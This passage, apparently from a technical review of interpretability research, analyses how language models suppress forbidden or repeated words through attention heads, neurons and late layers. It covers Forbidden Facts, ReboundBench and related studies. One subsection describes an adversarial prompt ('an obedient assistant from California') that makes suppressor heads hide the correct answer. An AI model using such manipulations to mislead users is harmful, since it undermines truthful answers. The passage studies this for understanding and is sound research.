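Dahiya and Blondin then took the head that did most to favour the right name at the end of training and traced it backwards. At the worst point it hardly looked at the second "John". They also copied the head's final weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. The table gives the "Mary" logit minus the "John" logit, so a negative number means that the model prefers the wrong name:

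| Model | Attention to second "John", worst point | Attention, end of training | Logit gap, worst point | Gap with the mature head inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.9% | 93.4% | −0.75 | +0.85 |
| Pythia 410M | 6.2% | 33.6% | −0.70 | +1.88 |
| Pythia 1B | 1.4% | 52.7% | −0.54 | +0.98 |

Replacing a single head's weights reversed the average preference in all three models. It moved the gap 35% to 68% of the way to its value in the fully trained model, so other components must also improve during training. In the smallest model, the head's attention to the second "John" rose from under 1% to 85% within a thousand training steps, as accuracy recovered.

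Like L10H7, these heads attend to a word and lower it, but here the word is the wrong answer. The measurements in the table also don't show whether the heads attend to "John" because the model is predicting it, which is what distinguishes copy suppression. The order of development fits the theory that suppression corrects early copying, but Dahiya and Blondin point out that the training data could also explain the order. They found the same order in two other GPT-2 training runs. In OLMo-1B, from a third model family, disrupting the activation at the repeated name helped early in training and did harm later, but they did not trace this to a particular head.

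In a larger model, suppression seems to be more specialised. Campregher and colleagues studied Pythia-6.9B, which has about a thousand heads compared with GPT-2 Small's 144. When the prompt stated the truth, the model again gave true answers less often after they strengthened three heads that suppress copying. But several important heads had a clear effect on some types of answer and hardly any on others. One head, L24H5, promoted copying the prompt's answer when it was a place and suppressed copying when it was a language. An average over all prompts would make that head look irrelevant. Campregher and colleagues caution that comparing two models from different families can't establish that size is the cause. Still, their result suggests that a head that lowers "bears" in a large model probably won't lower every other copied word.

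### Neurons that lower words

Feed-forward layers can also lower particular words. Each of their units, or neurons, adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron is active. Multiplying this vector by the unembedding shows which words the neuron raises or lowers:

$$\text{effect on logits} = W_U\, w_{\text{out}}$$

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues calculated this for every neuron in five versions of GPT-2 Medium, each trained from a different random starting point. Some neurons, called suppression neurons, lowered a small, related group of tokens and left most others nearly unchanged. One, for example, lowered tokens containing an opening parenthesis. Prediction neurons, which raise a related group, become more common from about the middle of the model onwards, but suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them in the final layers. The pattern was nearly the same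 in all five versions and in Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) also found that suppression neurons were densest in the final layers of every model it studied.

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is one that they lower. A neuron that lowers years, for example, is more active just before a year. They suggest that it fires when a year is plausible but not certain, and that prediction and suppression neurons together give a better-calibrated estimate than either alone. An active suppression neuron is therefore a sign that a word it lowers is a plausible next token, not that the word has been ruled out. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* reports that in some models, including Pythia, predictions sometimes become less certain in the final layers, which fits the idea that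 suppression reduces overconfidence.

Other neurons make a word less likely because it is the current token. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that over 80% of the neurons that activate on particular tokens write a vector pointing away from those tokens. A neuron that responds to "bears" would typically make an immediate second "bears" less likely. This can happen without an earlier prediction of the word, so suppression does not always depend on prior activation as it does in L10H7. The effect would do little to keep a forbidden word out of an answer several sentences later.

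Even whole layers partly cancel each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the vectors from neighbouring layers tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed accordingly. They interpret this as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing some of them.

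This mechanism is separate from copy suppression because it doesn't depend on a word having appeared earlier. It is also absent from GPT-2, where copy suppression is best documented. But it affects how to read the probe and lens results for newer models. If a forbidden concept is visible after one layer, the next layer may largely remove it, so a reading from a single layer is weaker evidence than one that persists across several.

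### Some heads do respond to negation

L10H7 and heads like it don't respond to "not", but other attention heads can. Yoon and colleagues identified five heads in Gemma 3 12B, an instruction-trained model, that help suppress the original answer when a question is negated. On 1,540 pairs of questions where the model had handled the negation correctly, they ran the negated version but replaced the five heads' outputs with those from the version without the negation. This shifted the normalised gap between the original answer and the alternative by 21.4%, compared with an average of 2.1% for random sets of heads. The same test on five heads in Gemma 3 4B gave a shift of 29.5%, though random heads there produced 12.0%.

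Yoon and colleagues replaced only what one head in the 12B model, L31H13, reads from answer tokens in the prompt. This raised the probability of the original answer by about 14% and slightly lowered that of the alternative. Like L10H7, this head makes a particular answer less likely, but the size of its effect depends on whether the question contains a negation. They tested questions about what is not the case, which differ from instructions about what not to say.

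## Which components carry out "do not say this word"

In *Forbidden Facts* (2023), Tony Wang, Miles Wang and colleagues told Meta's Llama-2 chat models to complete a factual statement truthfully, but forbade the true answer. They found that a small set of attention heads and feed-forward layers accounted for the suppression. The heads behave much like copy-suppression heads, and a mention of the answer that doesn't forbid it can also trigger them.

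### Forbidding the right answer

Each prompt starts with a system message describing an obedient assistant that answers truthfully in a single word. The message also forbids one word. The user's message is an unfinished fact, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". If the forbidden word is "California", the model can't be both truthful and obedient, and the researchers call this a competing prompt. They paired it with a non-competing prompt, which uses the same unfinished fact but forbids a wrong answer such as "floor", so the model can say "California".

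Forbidding the right answer cut its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a model would have said "California" with a probability of 99.9%, the odds are 999 to 1, and a thousandfold cut lowers the probability to about 50%. If the probability started at 99.99%, the model would still say "California" about 91% of the time. So even a cut this large doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid the word, and Llama-2 often, but not always, gave a wrong answer. According to Miles Wang's separate account, also called *Forbidden Facts*, the researchers kept only facts that the model knew and could suppress to a significant degree, so the average for all facts would presumably be smaller.

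### A score for each component

The residual stream is a running sum, so the researchers could split its final value into what each component added. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and one feed-forward layer. Together with the starting vector, that makes 1,057 components. They looked only at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

To score a component, they took its output from the competing run and put it into the sum from the non-competing run, leaving everything else unchanged:

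$$s_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{LO}_a\Big(r_i(p_{c}) + \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(p_{nc})\Big) - \text{LO}_a\Big(\sum_{j} r_j(p_{nc})\Big)\right]$$

Here $r_i(p)$ is what component $i$ adds on prompt $p$, and the subscripts $c$ and $nc$ stand for competing and non-competing. $\text{LO}_a$ is the logarithm of the odds of the right answer $a$, after the final normalisation and unembedding. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs of prompts. Suppose the base-10 log-odds of "California" are 4.0 in the non-competing run and 3.6 after swapping in one head. That head's score is −0.4, so it cuts the odds by a factor of about 2.5. Changes near certainty are easier to see in log-odds than in probabilities. A fall from 99.9999% to 99% is less than one percentage point, but it cuts the odds about ten-thousandfold.

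The researchers then ranked the components and found that swapping the top 35, made up of 28 heads and 7 feed-forward layers, was enough to match the effect of swapping all 1,057. (The abstract of the workshop version of *Forbidden Facts* gives 41.) Miles Wang's account attributes about 80% of the effect to the top 15 components. If 35 components produce the whole effect, the effects of the other 1,022 must roughly cancel out. Some of those consistently make the forbidden word more likely.

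Larger models needed about the same number of components, 36 in the 13B model and 34 in the 70B model. The 70B model has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,201 components by the same count, so the components needed for suppression are a much smaller share of the total.

This method measures only a component's direct effect on the output. It avoids the self-repair that complicates ablation, because every other component keeps its recorded output. But it would miss a head in an early layer that marked "California" as forbidden if that head worked by changing what later heads attend to. The 35 components suppress the word directly, and their scores don't show how the model determines which word to suppress.

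### Attending to the forbidden word

At the last position, the 28 suppressor heads place an average of 19.64% of their attention on the forbidden word, compared with 0.86% for the other heads. Their OV circuits, the weights that determine what a head writes, tend to lower the logit of whatever word the head attends to. For example, L18H9 (head 9 in layer 18) attends to "California" in the system message and makes the model less likely to say it.

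The heads differ in what they attend to and what they write, and Miles Wang found that some favour particular categories, such as countries, or particular words. The researchers didn't try to explain the seven feed-forward layers because they had little earlier work on reverse-engineering such layers to build on.

### How much of this is copy suppression?

Like L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, the Llama-2 heads respond to what the model is about to output. They attend more to the forbidden word when it is the answer the model would otherwise give. For a question about the Golden Gate Bridge, they attend more to "California" when it is forbidden than to "floor" when that is forbidden.

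The experiment's design makes it hard to separate the two mechanisms. Only the competing prompt contains the word "California", so a head that suppressed any predicted word already in the context would contribute to the thousandfold cut, whether or not the prompt forbade the word. A prompt such as "You are allowed to say the word California" would help separate them, because it includes the word without forbidding it.

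Still, ordinary copy suppression is unlikely to explain the whole drop in the word's odds. Chat models often answer with words from the prompt, for example when they pick one of several options or quote a document. They would be very bad at this if mentioning a word were enough to cut its odds a thousandfold. The prohibition probably makes the heads attend to the word more strongly, or makes them lower its odds more when they do.

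The prohibition may reach the heads through the vector at the forbidden word itself. In the Llama-2 prompt, the ban comes just before "California", so earlier layers can add information about the ban at that position. Zhou and colleagues found something similar for negation in Llama-3.1-8B. From the vector at the end of a phrase like "an amphibian", a simple classifier could tell whether "not" had come before the phrase, with nearly perfect accuracy by layer 4. The information is therefore available to later heads, but the result doesn't show that suppressor heads use it. A useful test would be to move the ban after the word, as in "California is the word you must not say", so that the vector at "California" could not contain information about the ban.

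*Forbidden Facts* investigates how the heads select the word. Swapping queries between competing and non-competing runs didn't change the attention to the forbidden word. Changing the key's positional information made no difference either, which suggests that the heads aren't just attending to a fixed slot in the template. Both the queries and the keys seemed to acquire the relevant information gradually over many layers, rather than from a single earlier component. The paper doesn't fully explain how even one head selects its target.

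The result for queries is consistent with copy suppression, in which the predicted word is part of the query. Both prompts in a pair ask the same question, so their queries should carry the same prediction, "California", and swapping them should change nothing. Swapping in a query from a question with a different answer, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", would be a better test.

### The assistant from California

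The researchers found a prompt that makes the heads suppress a word the prompt does not forbid. They began with a non-competing prompt that forbids "floor", to which Llama-2-7b-chat correctly answers "California". When they changed "an obedient assistant" to "an obedient assistant from California", the probability of "California" fell to 18% and "San Francisco" became the top answer. When Miles Wang ablated the strongest suppressor head, "California" became the top answer again, so the error depends on that head.

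A head that combines several rough cues would make this mistake. For example, suppose a head adds 3 to a token's attention score if the token matches the expected answer and 3 if the prompt forbids it, while 50 other tokens score 0. If the expected answer is "California" and the prompt forbids it, "California" scores 6 and gets 89% of the head's attention. If the prompt mentions "California" but forbids "floor" instead, both words score 3 and each gets 22%. The head then suppresses "California" as much as "floor". Since the model wouldn't have said "floor" anyway, only the suppression of "California" affects the answer.

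The mistake also depends on particular words. Miles Wang reports that the strongest suppressor head tends to attend to "California" in particular, and that the attack works best when the head attends weakly to the forbidden word. In a variant that describes the assistant as "to Trump" and asks for the 45th US president, the model's top answer changes from "Trump" to "Great".

This is the best evidence in the study that the heads resemble copy suppressors, because they lower a word that is both in the context and expected, even though the prompt doesn't forbid it. But the prompt does forbid a different word. Running it with "from California" and no forbidden word would show whether the heads do this only when the context contains a prohibition.

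### A weak model or the wrong units

*Forbidden Facts* offers two explanations for why the mechanism looks messy. One is that Llama-2-7b-chat is a weak model that never learned a clean way to obey the instruction. The researchers found a version of the California attack for the 13B model but not for the 70B model, which fits this explanation. However, the 70B model was much harder to run and search, so not finding an attack is weak evidence. A model can also be hard to fool without having a simple mechanism, and the 70B model needed about as many components as the others.

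The other explanation is that attention heads and feed-forward layers are the wrong units to study. A simple mechanism could be spread over many heads, each of which also does unrelated work, and would then look like 28 heads with different behaviors. This is plausible because Campregher and colleagues found a head in Pythia-6.9B that promotes or suppresses copying depending on the type of answer.

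If heads are the wrong units, learned features might be better. Feature steering had limited success in the Taboo study by Candussio and colleagues, but that isn't decisive evidence against this idea. They found each word's feature by using an Italian prompt meaning "The forbidden word is", followed by the word, and choosing the feature most active at the word itself. That feature may represent the word's meaning rather than the ban. They also averaged the features for all the forbidden words on a card into one steering direction, so with five words, each word's feature contributes only a fifth of the average.

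Miles Wang raises a third possibility, that the behaviour has no description much shorter than the full computation. But the researchers found prompts that made the model fail in a predictable way by studying the heads, so at least part of the behaviour has a simpler description. I expect a partial explanation like this is more realistic than a complete circuit, at least with heads as the units of analysis.

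### Suppression in newer chat models

Mann and colleagues ablated the heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time, using prompts containing "do not mention" followed by a word. For most heads, this barely changed the word's logit, but for a few it changed the logit by up to 4. Typically, 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the effect they call rebound. This supports the earlier finding that a small share of the heads matters, although ablation includes a head's indirect effects through later layers, which the Llama-2 scores leave out.

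In the ablations, 29.7% of heads also count as suppressing the forbidden word and 26.7% as amplifying it. Since few heads matter, those shares must include many with tiny effects. The ablations don't settle the question about copy suppression either, because a head that suppresses any repeated word would also count as a suppressor.

Several studies of 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, all with 32 layers, allow a rough comparison of where the work happens. The first row of the table comes from Ramnauth and Scassellati, followed by Mann and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*:

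| Task | What the researchers measured | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a concept out of a description | Heads that attend more to the concept when the prompt forbids it than when it requests it | 8–15 |
| "Do not mention" a word | Heads whose ablation most affects the word | 8–13 for suppressors, 12–17 for amplifiers |
| Complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" | Attention layers that the correct answer depends on | Around 14 |
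| List three answers without repeating any | Attention output that lowers earlier answers | From 28 |

The first three tasks contain an explicit prohibition or negation, and the results for all three point to the middle of the model. The last task contains neither a negated phrase nor a named forbidden word, and its suppression happens near the end of the model. Middle layers may process what the prompt rules out, while late layers make particular words less likely when they are about to be repeated. This is only a hypothesis, because the methods differ too much and no study in the table tested both stages on the same prompts.

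Yan and Jia give the most detailed account of a model successfully avoiding words. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and analysed only the cases where all three answers were correct. A model listing American cities has to avoid repeating "Los Angeles" after saying it once, even though it is still a correct answer.

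The models avoid repetition by suppressing answers they have already given. At every step, feed-forward layers from the middle of the model onwards promote all three answers, including the earlier ones. In the late layers, attention to the earlier answers suppresses them. Yan and Jia blocked attention from the last position to those answers, compared the feed-forward outputs, and concluded that the feed-forward layers amplify the suppression that attention starts. The seven unexplained feed-forward layers in Llama-2 might do the same for a forbidden word.

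This task lies between copy suppression and an explicit ban. The model suppresses words it was about to repeat, as L10H7 does, but here the task requires it to. Suppression plays a smaller part with negated phrases. Zhou and colleagues found that mid-layer attention promoted alternatives, such as "solid" for "not gas", in more than 80% of their examples, and suppressed words related to the excluded concept in just over 30%.

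Newer models also contain components that work against the instruction. In Llama-3.1-8B, Zhou and colleagues traced answers such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird" to attention heads just past the middle of the model, which promote words associated with the phrase regardless of the "not". Disabling attention from one layer onwards, with the layer chosen to give the best result, raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) found that in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, late attention suppressed the forbidden word while feed-forward layers promoted it. Whether the word appears therefore depends on the balance between components.

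Reasoning models can also remove forbidden words before they answer, by drafting a description in their reasoning, checking it against the list and replacing words. Candussio and colleagues gave the Taboo cards to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with the forbidden words listed in the prompt. It followed the rules on 97.4% of cards when it could reason first and 72.2% when it couldn't. With reasoning, it never used the exact forbidden words, and its only violations were related forms of them. Patching only the position where the answer begins, as the Llama-2 study did, would miss any suppression that happens during the reasoning.

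## Why the forbidden word sometimes comes out

A model may say a forbidden word because the word was already very likely and the instruction didn't lower its probability enough. It may also say the word because the instruction made it more likely by mentioning it. Rana measured both effects in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model from Alibaba. In the first version of the study, from January 2026, Rana attributed most failures to the instruction's mention of the word. In the corrected version, from November, Rana attributes most of them to the instruction not lowering the word's probability enough.

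### The pull of the natural answer

Each of the 2,500 prompts leaves one word to fill in. Some are idioms, such as "A bird in the hand is worth two in the", where the missing word is "bush". Others are facts, common sense ("You use scissors to ___ paper") or more open-ended creative sentences. The avoidance instruction forbids the expected answer, as in "Do not use the word 'book' in your answer." Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt, 40,000 in all, and checked them for the forbidden word.

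Baseline pull, which Rana calls semantic pressure, is the probability that the model would say the word if nothing forbade it. It adds up the probabilities of the word's written variants, such as "Paris" and "PARIS":

$$P_0 = \sum_{v \in V(X)} P(v \mid \text{prompt without the instruction})$$

Here $X$ is the forbidden word and $V(X)$ is the set of its variants. The stronger the pull, the more often the model breaks the rule. Rana fitted this curve to the results:

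$$P(\text{violation}) = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0) \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

For a word with a pull of 0.1, the number inside the brackets is −2.67, and the curve gives a violation rate of 6.5%. For a word with a pull of 0.95, the number is −0.33 and the rate is 42%. The measured rates range from 5% in the group with the lowest pull to 44% in the group with the highest, so the prohibition worked more than half the time even when the model was otherwise almost certain to say the word.

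The slope estimate is precise (95% confidence interval 2.53 to 3.01), but few prompts lie in the middle of the range. In the January version, 1,193 prompts had a pull below 0.2 and 916 had a pull of at least 0.8, which leaves 391 in between.

At a pull of zero, the logistic curve still gives a violation rate of 5%, and for any word with a pull below about 0.06 it predicts more appearances with the prohibition than without it. This could be an artefact of the fit, because a logistic curve can't reach zero. But Rana also compared the word's probability with and without the instruction, and found that the instruction had raised it in failures at low pull. Some of this is to be expected, because a word with almost no pull will rarely come out unless something has made it more likely.

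These prompts have one place where the word fits, and obeying usually means giving an unnatural or wrong answer. In a description of the Arctic, the model is less likely to write "polar bears" at any one point, but there are many points where it could. If the word still had a 1% chance at each of 20 places, it would appear at least once in 18% of descriptions.

### The last six layers

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. With the logit lens, and by splitting the word's final logit into what each component added, Rana found that failures and successes separate in layers 22 to 27. The contributions at layer 27, in logits, were:

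| Component | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer | +12.4 | +9.7 |
| Attention | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Sum | +11.6 | +8.5 |

The sums differ by 3.1 logits, which would multiply the odds of the forbidden word by about 22 if the scores of the competing words stayed the same. Most of the difference comes from the feed-forward layer, which raises the forbidden word's score more in failures than in successes. Attention lowers the score slightly in both.

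The +9.7 in successes doesn't mean that the model almost said the word, because the same layer may have raised an acceptable answer by 12. Attention may matter more than its small direct contribution suggests, because feed-forward layers take attention's output as part of their input. In the list-making task that Yan and Jia studied, feed-forward layers amplified a suppression that attention had started. Here, attention could be carrying the instruction to a feed-forward layer, which then pushes less strongly towards the word.

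Rana also patched activations between a run with the instruction and a run without it. In the late layers, patching in activations from the run without the instruction undid the instruction's effect, and patching in the other direction reproduced it.

This is good evidence that the effect is present in the late layers, but weaker evidence that it originates there. Rana swapped the entire residual stream. After the last layer, the residual stream at the answer position fully determines the next word, so a swap there must transfer the effect. A swap in an early layer leaves the instruction's tokens in place, and later attention heads can still attend to them. So we would expect late swaps to work better even if the word to suppress had been determined much earlier.

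The January version reported that, on prompts with a pull of at least 0.8, inserting activations from the run without the instruction into layers 0 to 22 lowered the forbidden word's probability by as much as 0.2. From layer 24 onwards, the same swap raised the probability, but by no more than 0.07. Rana took this reversal as proof that the last layers override the instruction. Yet the word came out in under half of the answers to these prompts, so restoring the final activations should have raised its probability by far more than 0.07.

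### Priming or weak suppression

The corrected version sorts failures by how the instruction changed the word's probability:

| Effect of the instruction | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Raised the probability | 27.2% |
| Lowered it, but not enough | 39.9% |
| Changed it little | 32.9% |

Only the failures in the first row fit priming, in which naming a word makes the model more likely to say it. The other two rows account for 72.8% of failures, and in those the word came out because the instruction had too little effect.

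Priming, where the instruction raises the word's probability, also occurred in 12.8% of successes. If about a fifth of cases were failures, as in the January count, priming occurred in roughly one case in six overall, and in most of those the model still avoided the word. A rise from 1% to 3%, for example, counts as priming but seldom leads to a violation.

Among prompts with similar pull, the instruction lowered the word's probability by 0.63 less in failures than in successes. Part of this gap follows from how failure is defined. Suppose 200 prompts all have a pull of 0.9, and the instruction lowers the word's probability to 0.1 on half of them but only to 0.8 on the rest. With one answer per prompt, we would expect 10 failures from the first half and 80 from the second. The average reduction would be 0.18 among failures and 0.67 among successes, a gap of 0.49, because sorting the answers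 by whether the word came out puts most of the badly suppressed prompts among the failures.

The gap of 0.63 still shows that the instruction works very well on some prompts and hardly at all on others with the same baseline pull, so something other than baseline pull must matter a great deal. If the instruction had lowered the word's probability to 0.45 on all 200 prompts, every failure would be due to chance in sampling and there would be no gap.

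### Attention was a poor sign of priming

In January, Rana classified 87.5% of failures as priming and the other 12.5% as overrides, in which the instruction did suppress the word but the late feed-forward layers outweighed the suppression. A failure counted as priming if the instruction had raised the word's probability, or if the model attended more to the forbidden word than to the negation. For the idiom prompt "By the", with "book" forbidden, the attention score was 0.30 for "book" and 0.11 for the negation, and the model answered "book".

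The January version did not report how often the attention pattern occurred when the model obeyed. The corrected version does, and the pattern turns out to be slightly more common in successes:

| Sign of priming | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| More attention to the word than to the negation | 89.6% | 92.6% |
| Instruction raised the word's probability | 27.2% | 12.8% |

Seeing the attention pattern should make us very slightly less confident that the model will fail. When the forbidden word's probability rises, the odds of failure roughly double, but most failures happen without such a rise.

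Strong attention to the forbidden word doesn't show whether a head makes the word more or less likely. We should have expected this, because the suppressor heads in Llama-2 also attend strongly to the word, and they make it less likely.

One of the January examples also implied an impossible probability. For "The official currency of Brazil is", Rana reported that the instruction had lowered the probability of "Real" by 0.92 and that 0.82 remained. The probability without the instruction would then have been 1.74, but a probability can't exceed 1. The list of variants may be the cause. It included both "Paris" and "Paris.", and adding their probabilities counts every "Paris." twice.

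The correction also weakens the advice that came with the first version. Rana had said the strongest practical lesson was not to name the forbidden word, and suggested two untested alternatives: forbidding a whole category or using a hint such as "Avoid the word that rhymes with 'ferris'". These could help with the roughly one quarter of failures that involve priming, but a vaguer instruction might also suppress the word less.

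### ReboundBench

Mann and colleagues make the stronger claim that telling a model "do not mention X" makes X more likely, an effect called ironic rebound. In Wegner's experiments, rebound came after people stopped avoiding a thought, whereas here the instruction is still in force. They built ReboundBench, a set of about 5,000 prompts that each give a topic, forbid a word and then add distracting text. In one prompt, the topic is farm animals, the instruction is "Do not mention sheep", and the distracting text is a sentence about people raising cows and pigs for food.

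The distractors range from 0 to 1,024 tokens and come in three kinds. Semantic distractors are about the topic but leave out the forbidden word, syntactic ones are grammatical filler, and repetitive ones restate the surrounding text. The researchers treat distractor length as cognitive load, by analogy with the human experiments in which a second task made suppression harder. They express length as a rank $\ell$, from 0 for the shortest distractor to 1 for the longest.

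They don't let the model write an answer. They read off the probability that the forbidden word comes next and compare it with a baseline:

$$\Delta s(\ell) = \log_2 p(\text{forbidden} \mid \ell) - \mu_{\text{base}}$$

$\mu_{\text{base}}$ is the average of the same logarithm over the longest 5% of distractors. The result is in bits, and each bit is a doubling, so a rebound of 3 bits means the word is eight times as likely as after a very long distractor.

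Mann and colleagues tested nine models. The table gives the average rebound in bits over the whole range of lengths, with negative values counted as zero:

| Model | Semantic | Syntactic | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.73 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| LFM2-350M | 2.09 | 2.49 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-410M | 2.89 | 1.62 | 0.21 |
| Bloom-560M | 4.26 | 0.88 | 4.35 |
| OPT-2.7B | 3.61 | 3.50 | 1.49 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.83 | 2.58 | 0.31 |
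| Qwen3-14B | 2.33 | 3.64 | 2.35 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 4.06 | 3.80 | 3.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

On average, semantic distractors produce the most rebound and repetition the least, as the researchers conclude, but the full ordering holds in only four of the nine models. In Bloom, repetition produced slightly more rebound than related text did.

Distractor text related to the forbidden word may also make the word more likely without weakening the instruction. After a sentence about cows and pigs, "sheep" is a natural next word whether or not it is forbidden.

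Models that distinguished more sharply between neutral and negative statements about a concept tended to have longer-lasting rebound (r ≈ 0.44). If that correlation was calculated across the nine models, one this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

GPT-OSS-20B is the clear exception, with almost no rebound. Mann and colleagues suggest this may be due to its training on more synthetic data or a difference in its architecture. The test is also a poor fit for this model because OpenAI trained it to reason before answering, so its next-word probabilities right after a bare text prompt may have little to do with what it would write in normal use.

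### "Do not mention sheep" and "sheep"

The choice of baseline makes the rebound hard to interpret. Mann and colleagues assume that after a very long distractor the instruction has lost its force and the word returns to its natural probability. But by then the text may have changed topic, and the instruction may still have an effect. Suppose the natural probability of "sheep" is 1 in 1,000, the prohibition lowers it to 1 in 4,000, and after a thousand tokens of distraction it is 1 in 8,000. The measured rebound would be 1 bit, even though the prohibition had made the word four times less likely.

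The measure also can't show that load strengthens rebound as the human theory predicts, because its baseline comes from the highest load, where rebound must therefore average about zero. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and distractor, rebound falls to half its peak before the load reaches a quarter of its range. The distractor lengths increase in powers of two, so if each length is equally common, a quarter of the range is only a few tokens. The paper's summary that rebound "intensifies with longer or semantic distractors" is hard to reconcile with this early decline. Rebound that peaks just after the word and then fades looks more like a recency effect than a failure under load.

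The second comparison is better because it uses a neutral prompt with a distractor of the same length, which removes the distractor's effect. However, the neutral prompt omits the whole instruction, including the forbidden word, so the mention confound remains. The recent appearance of "sheep" could explain the result even if "do not" had no effect. Neither comparison includes a request to mention sheep, so neither can test for ironic excess.

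A word can become much more likely in a model's output just by appearing in the prompt. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put other text in front of questions such as "What color are mangoes on the inside?" Any word in that text became more likely as the answer, even when the text was a single random word like "Promotion". They call this contextual entrainment. Such words typically started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the added text could make them 10 to 100 times as likely. Although the added text contained no prohibition, this increase of 3.3 to 6.6 bits is at least as large as most of the average rebounds in the table.

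*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) reports a version of the effect for whole sentences in 26 models from seven families. This version was weaker in larger models. Niu and colleagues also found the effect in an instruction-trained Llama model.

The ranking of models in ReboundBench gives some support to the same conclusion. Averaged over the three kinds of distractor, rebound is largest in GPT-NeoX, Bloom and OPT. Their developers trained them only to predict text, not to follow instructions, so a failed attempt to obey is unlikely to explain their results. GPT-2 Small and Pythia were trained the same way but show much less rebound, so the pattern is only suggestive.

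The words "do not" could still contribute to the forbidden word coming out. Niu and colleagues found that false statements increase a word's probability more than true ones, so the surrounding sentence does affect the strength of entrainment. A prohibition could also strengthen or weaken it. A test would compare "Do not mention sheep", "Mention sheep" and a neutral sentence ending in "sheep", all placed at the same distance from the point of measurement. The abstract of the later conference version by Mann and colleagues repeats the claims about rebound but does not describe such a control.

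### Amplifying heads

The ablations in Llama-3-8B-Instruct have the same problem. Mann and colleagues found a few attention heads that make the forbidden word more likely, the strongest in layers 12 to 17, and describe them as the source of ironic rebound. But a head that copies any recent word would produce the same result in this test.

Such copying heads exist in a closely related model. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts like "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". In the cases they analysed, the first sentence reduced the right answer's lead over "Tokyo" by an average of 3.86 logits, cutting its odds relative to "Tokyo" by a factor of about 47. They then searched for heads whose removal would undo this effect.

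The search covered 19 types of relation, from capitals to parts of objects. A set of 80 of the model's 1,024 heads, found on a mixture of all the types, recovered 1.46 times the lead that the distracting sentence had taken away. Heads found on the type being tested recovered about as much, 1.40 times the loss. Heads that turned up in few of the separate searches recovered only 0.08 times the loss. So the model seems to have a largely shared set of heads that reuse words from the context, although some depend on the kind of relation.

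If the amplifying heads belong to this set, ablating them should also make "sheep" less likely after a neutral mention. If they respond specifically to a prohibition, ablating them should have little effect after a neutral mention. The two models have the same number of layers and heads, so comparing the lists of heads would be an easy first step.

The difference in layers between the two studies also needs explaining. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mann and colleagues found that heads in layers 0 to 7 mostly suppress the forbidden word, that layers 8 to 16 contain strong effects in both directions, and that effects are small from layer 20 onwards. In Qwen, Rana found that failures and successes diverge at layers 22 to 27 out of 28. Relative to depth, the strongest amplifying heads in Llama are about 40 to 50% of the way through the network, while the divergence in Qwen is in the last fifth.

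These results may describe two parts of one process. Ablating a head also removes its influence on later layers, while Rana's logit contributions measure only direct effects. A middle-layer head could pass information about "sheep" forward, and a late feed-forward layer could then turn it into a high logit for the word. Mann and colleagues ablated only attention heads, so their results would not have shown the feed-forward layer's role. Researchers could test this by ablating Llama's amplifying heads and checking whether the late feed-forward layers then contribute less to the word's logit.

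The early suppression is harder to interpret because many later computations depend on early heads, and removing one can disturb the output in ways unrelated to the instruction. To attribute these effects to the instruction, the researchers would need to show that the effects disappear when the prompt doesn't forbid the word.

### Does naming the word help?

Someone writing a prompt has little reason to care whether "do not" or "sheep" causes the problem, because an explicit prohibition needs both. It is more useful to compare prompts with and without the prohibition, and the results of that comparison depend heavily on the model and the task.

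In the Taboo study by Candussio and colleagues, listing the forbidden words in the prompt made models follow the rules much more often. With its reasoning turned off, gpt-oss-20b followed the rules on only 24.7% of cards without the list, because the forbidden words are the obvious ones for describing the target. With the list, it followed them on 72.2%. Gemma 3 4B improved even more.

Telling some older chat models to avoid a topic didn't help. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) reports that OpenHermes models mentioned a topic marginally more often when the prompt told them to avoid it. When the user asked about the topic directly, the models often either ignored the instruction or answered the question and then apologised, explaining that they weren't allowed to discuss it.

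Ramnauth and Scassellati found that the concept's name appeared in 48.3% of answers when the prompt requested it and 10.0% when the prompt left it out. They report 0% when the prompt forbade it, but that figure excludes the answers that broke the rule. With those included, it may be about 8%, only slightly lower than when the prompt left the concept out.

These differences are roughly what baseline pull would predict. The pull towards the forbidden words on a Taboo card is strong, so an instruction can prevent many mentions. If the model would mention a concept in only one answer in ten, the instruction can lower that rate by at most ten percentage points, and a little priming can cancel much of the reduction. If the concept would hardly ever have come up, the instruction can prevent almost no mentions and may occasionally introduce the word.

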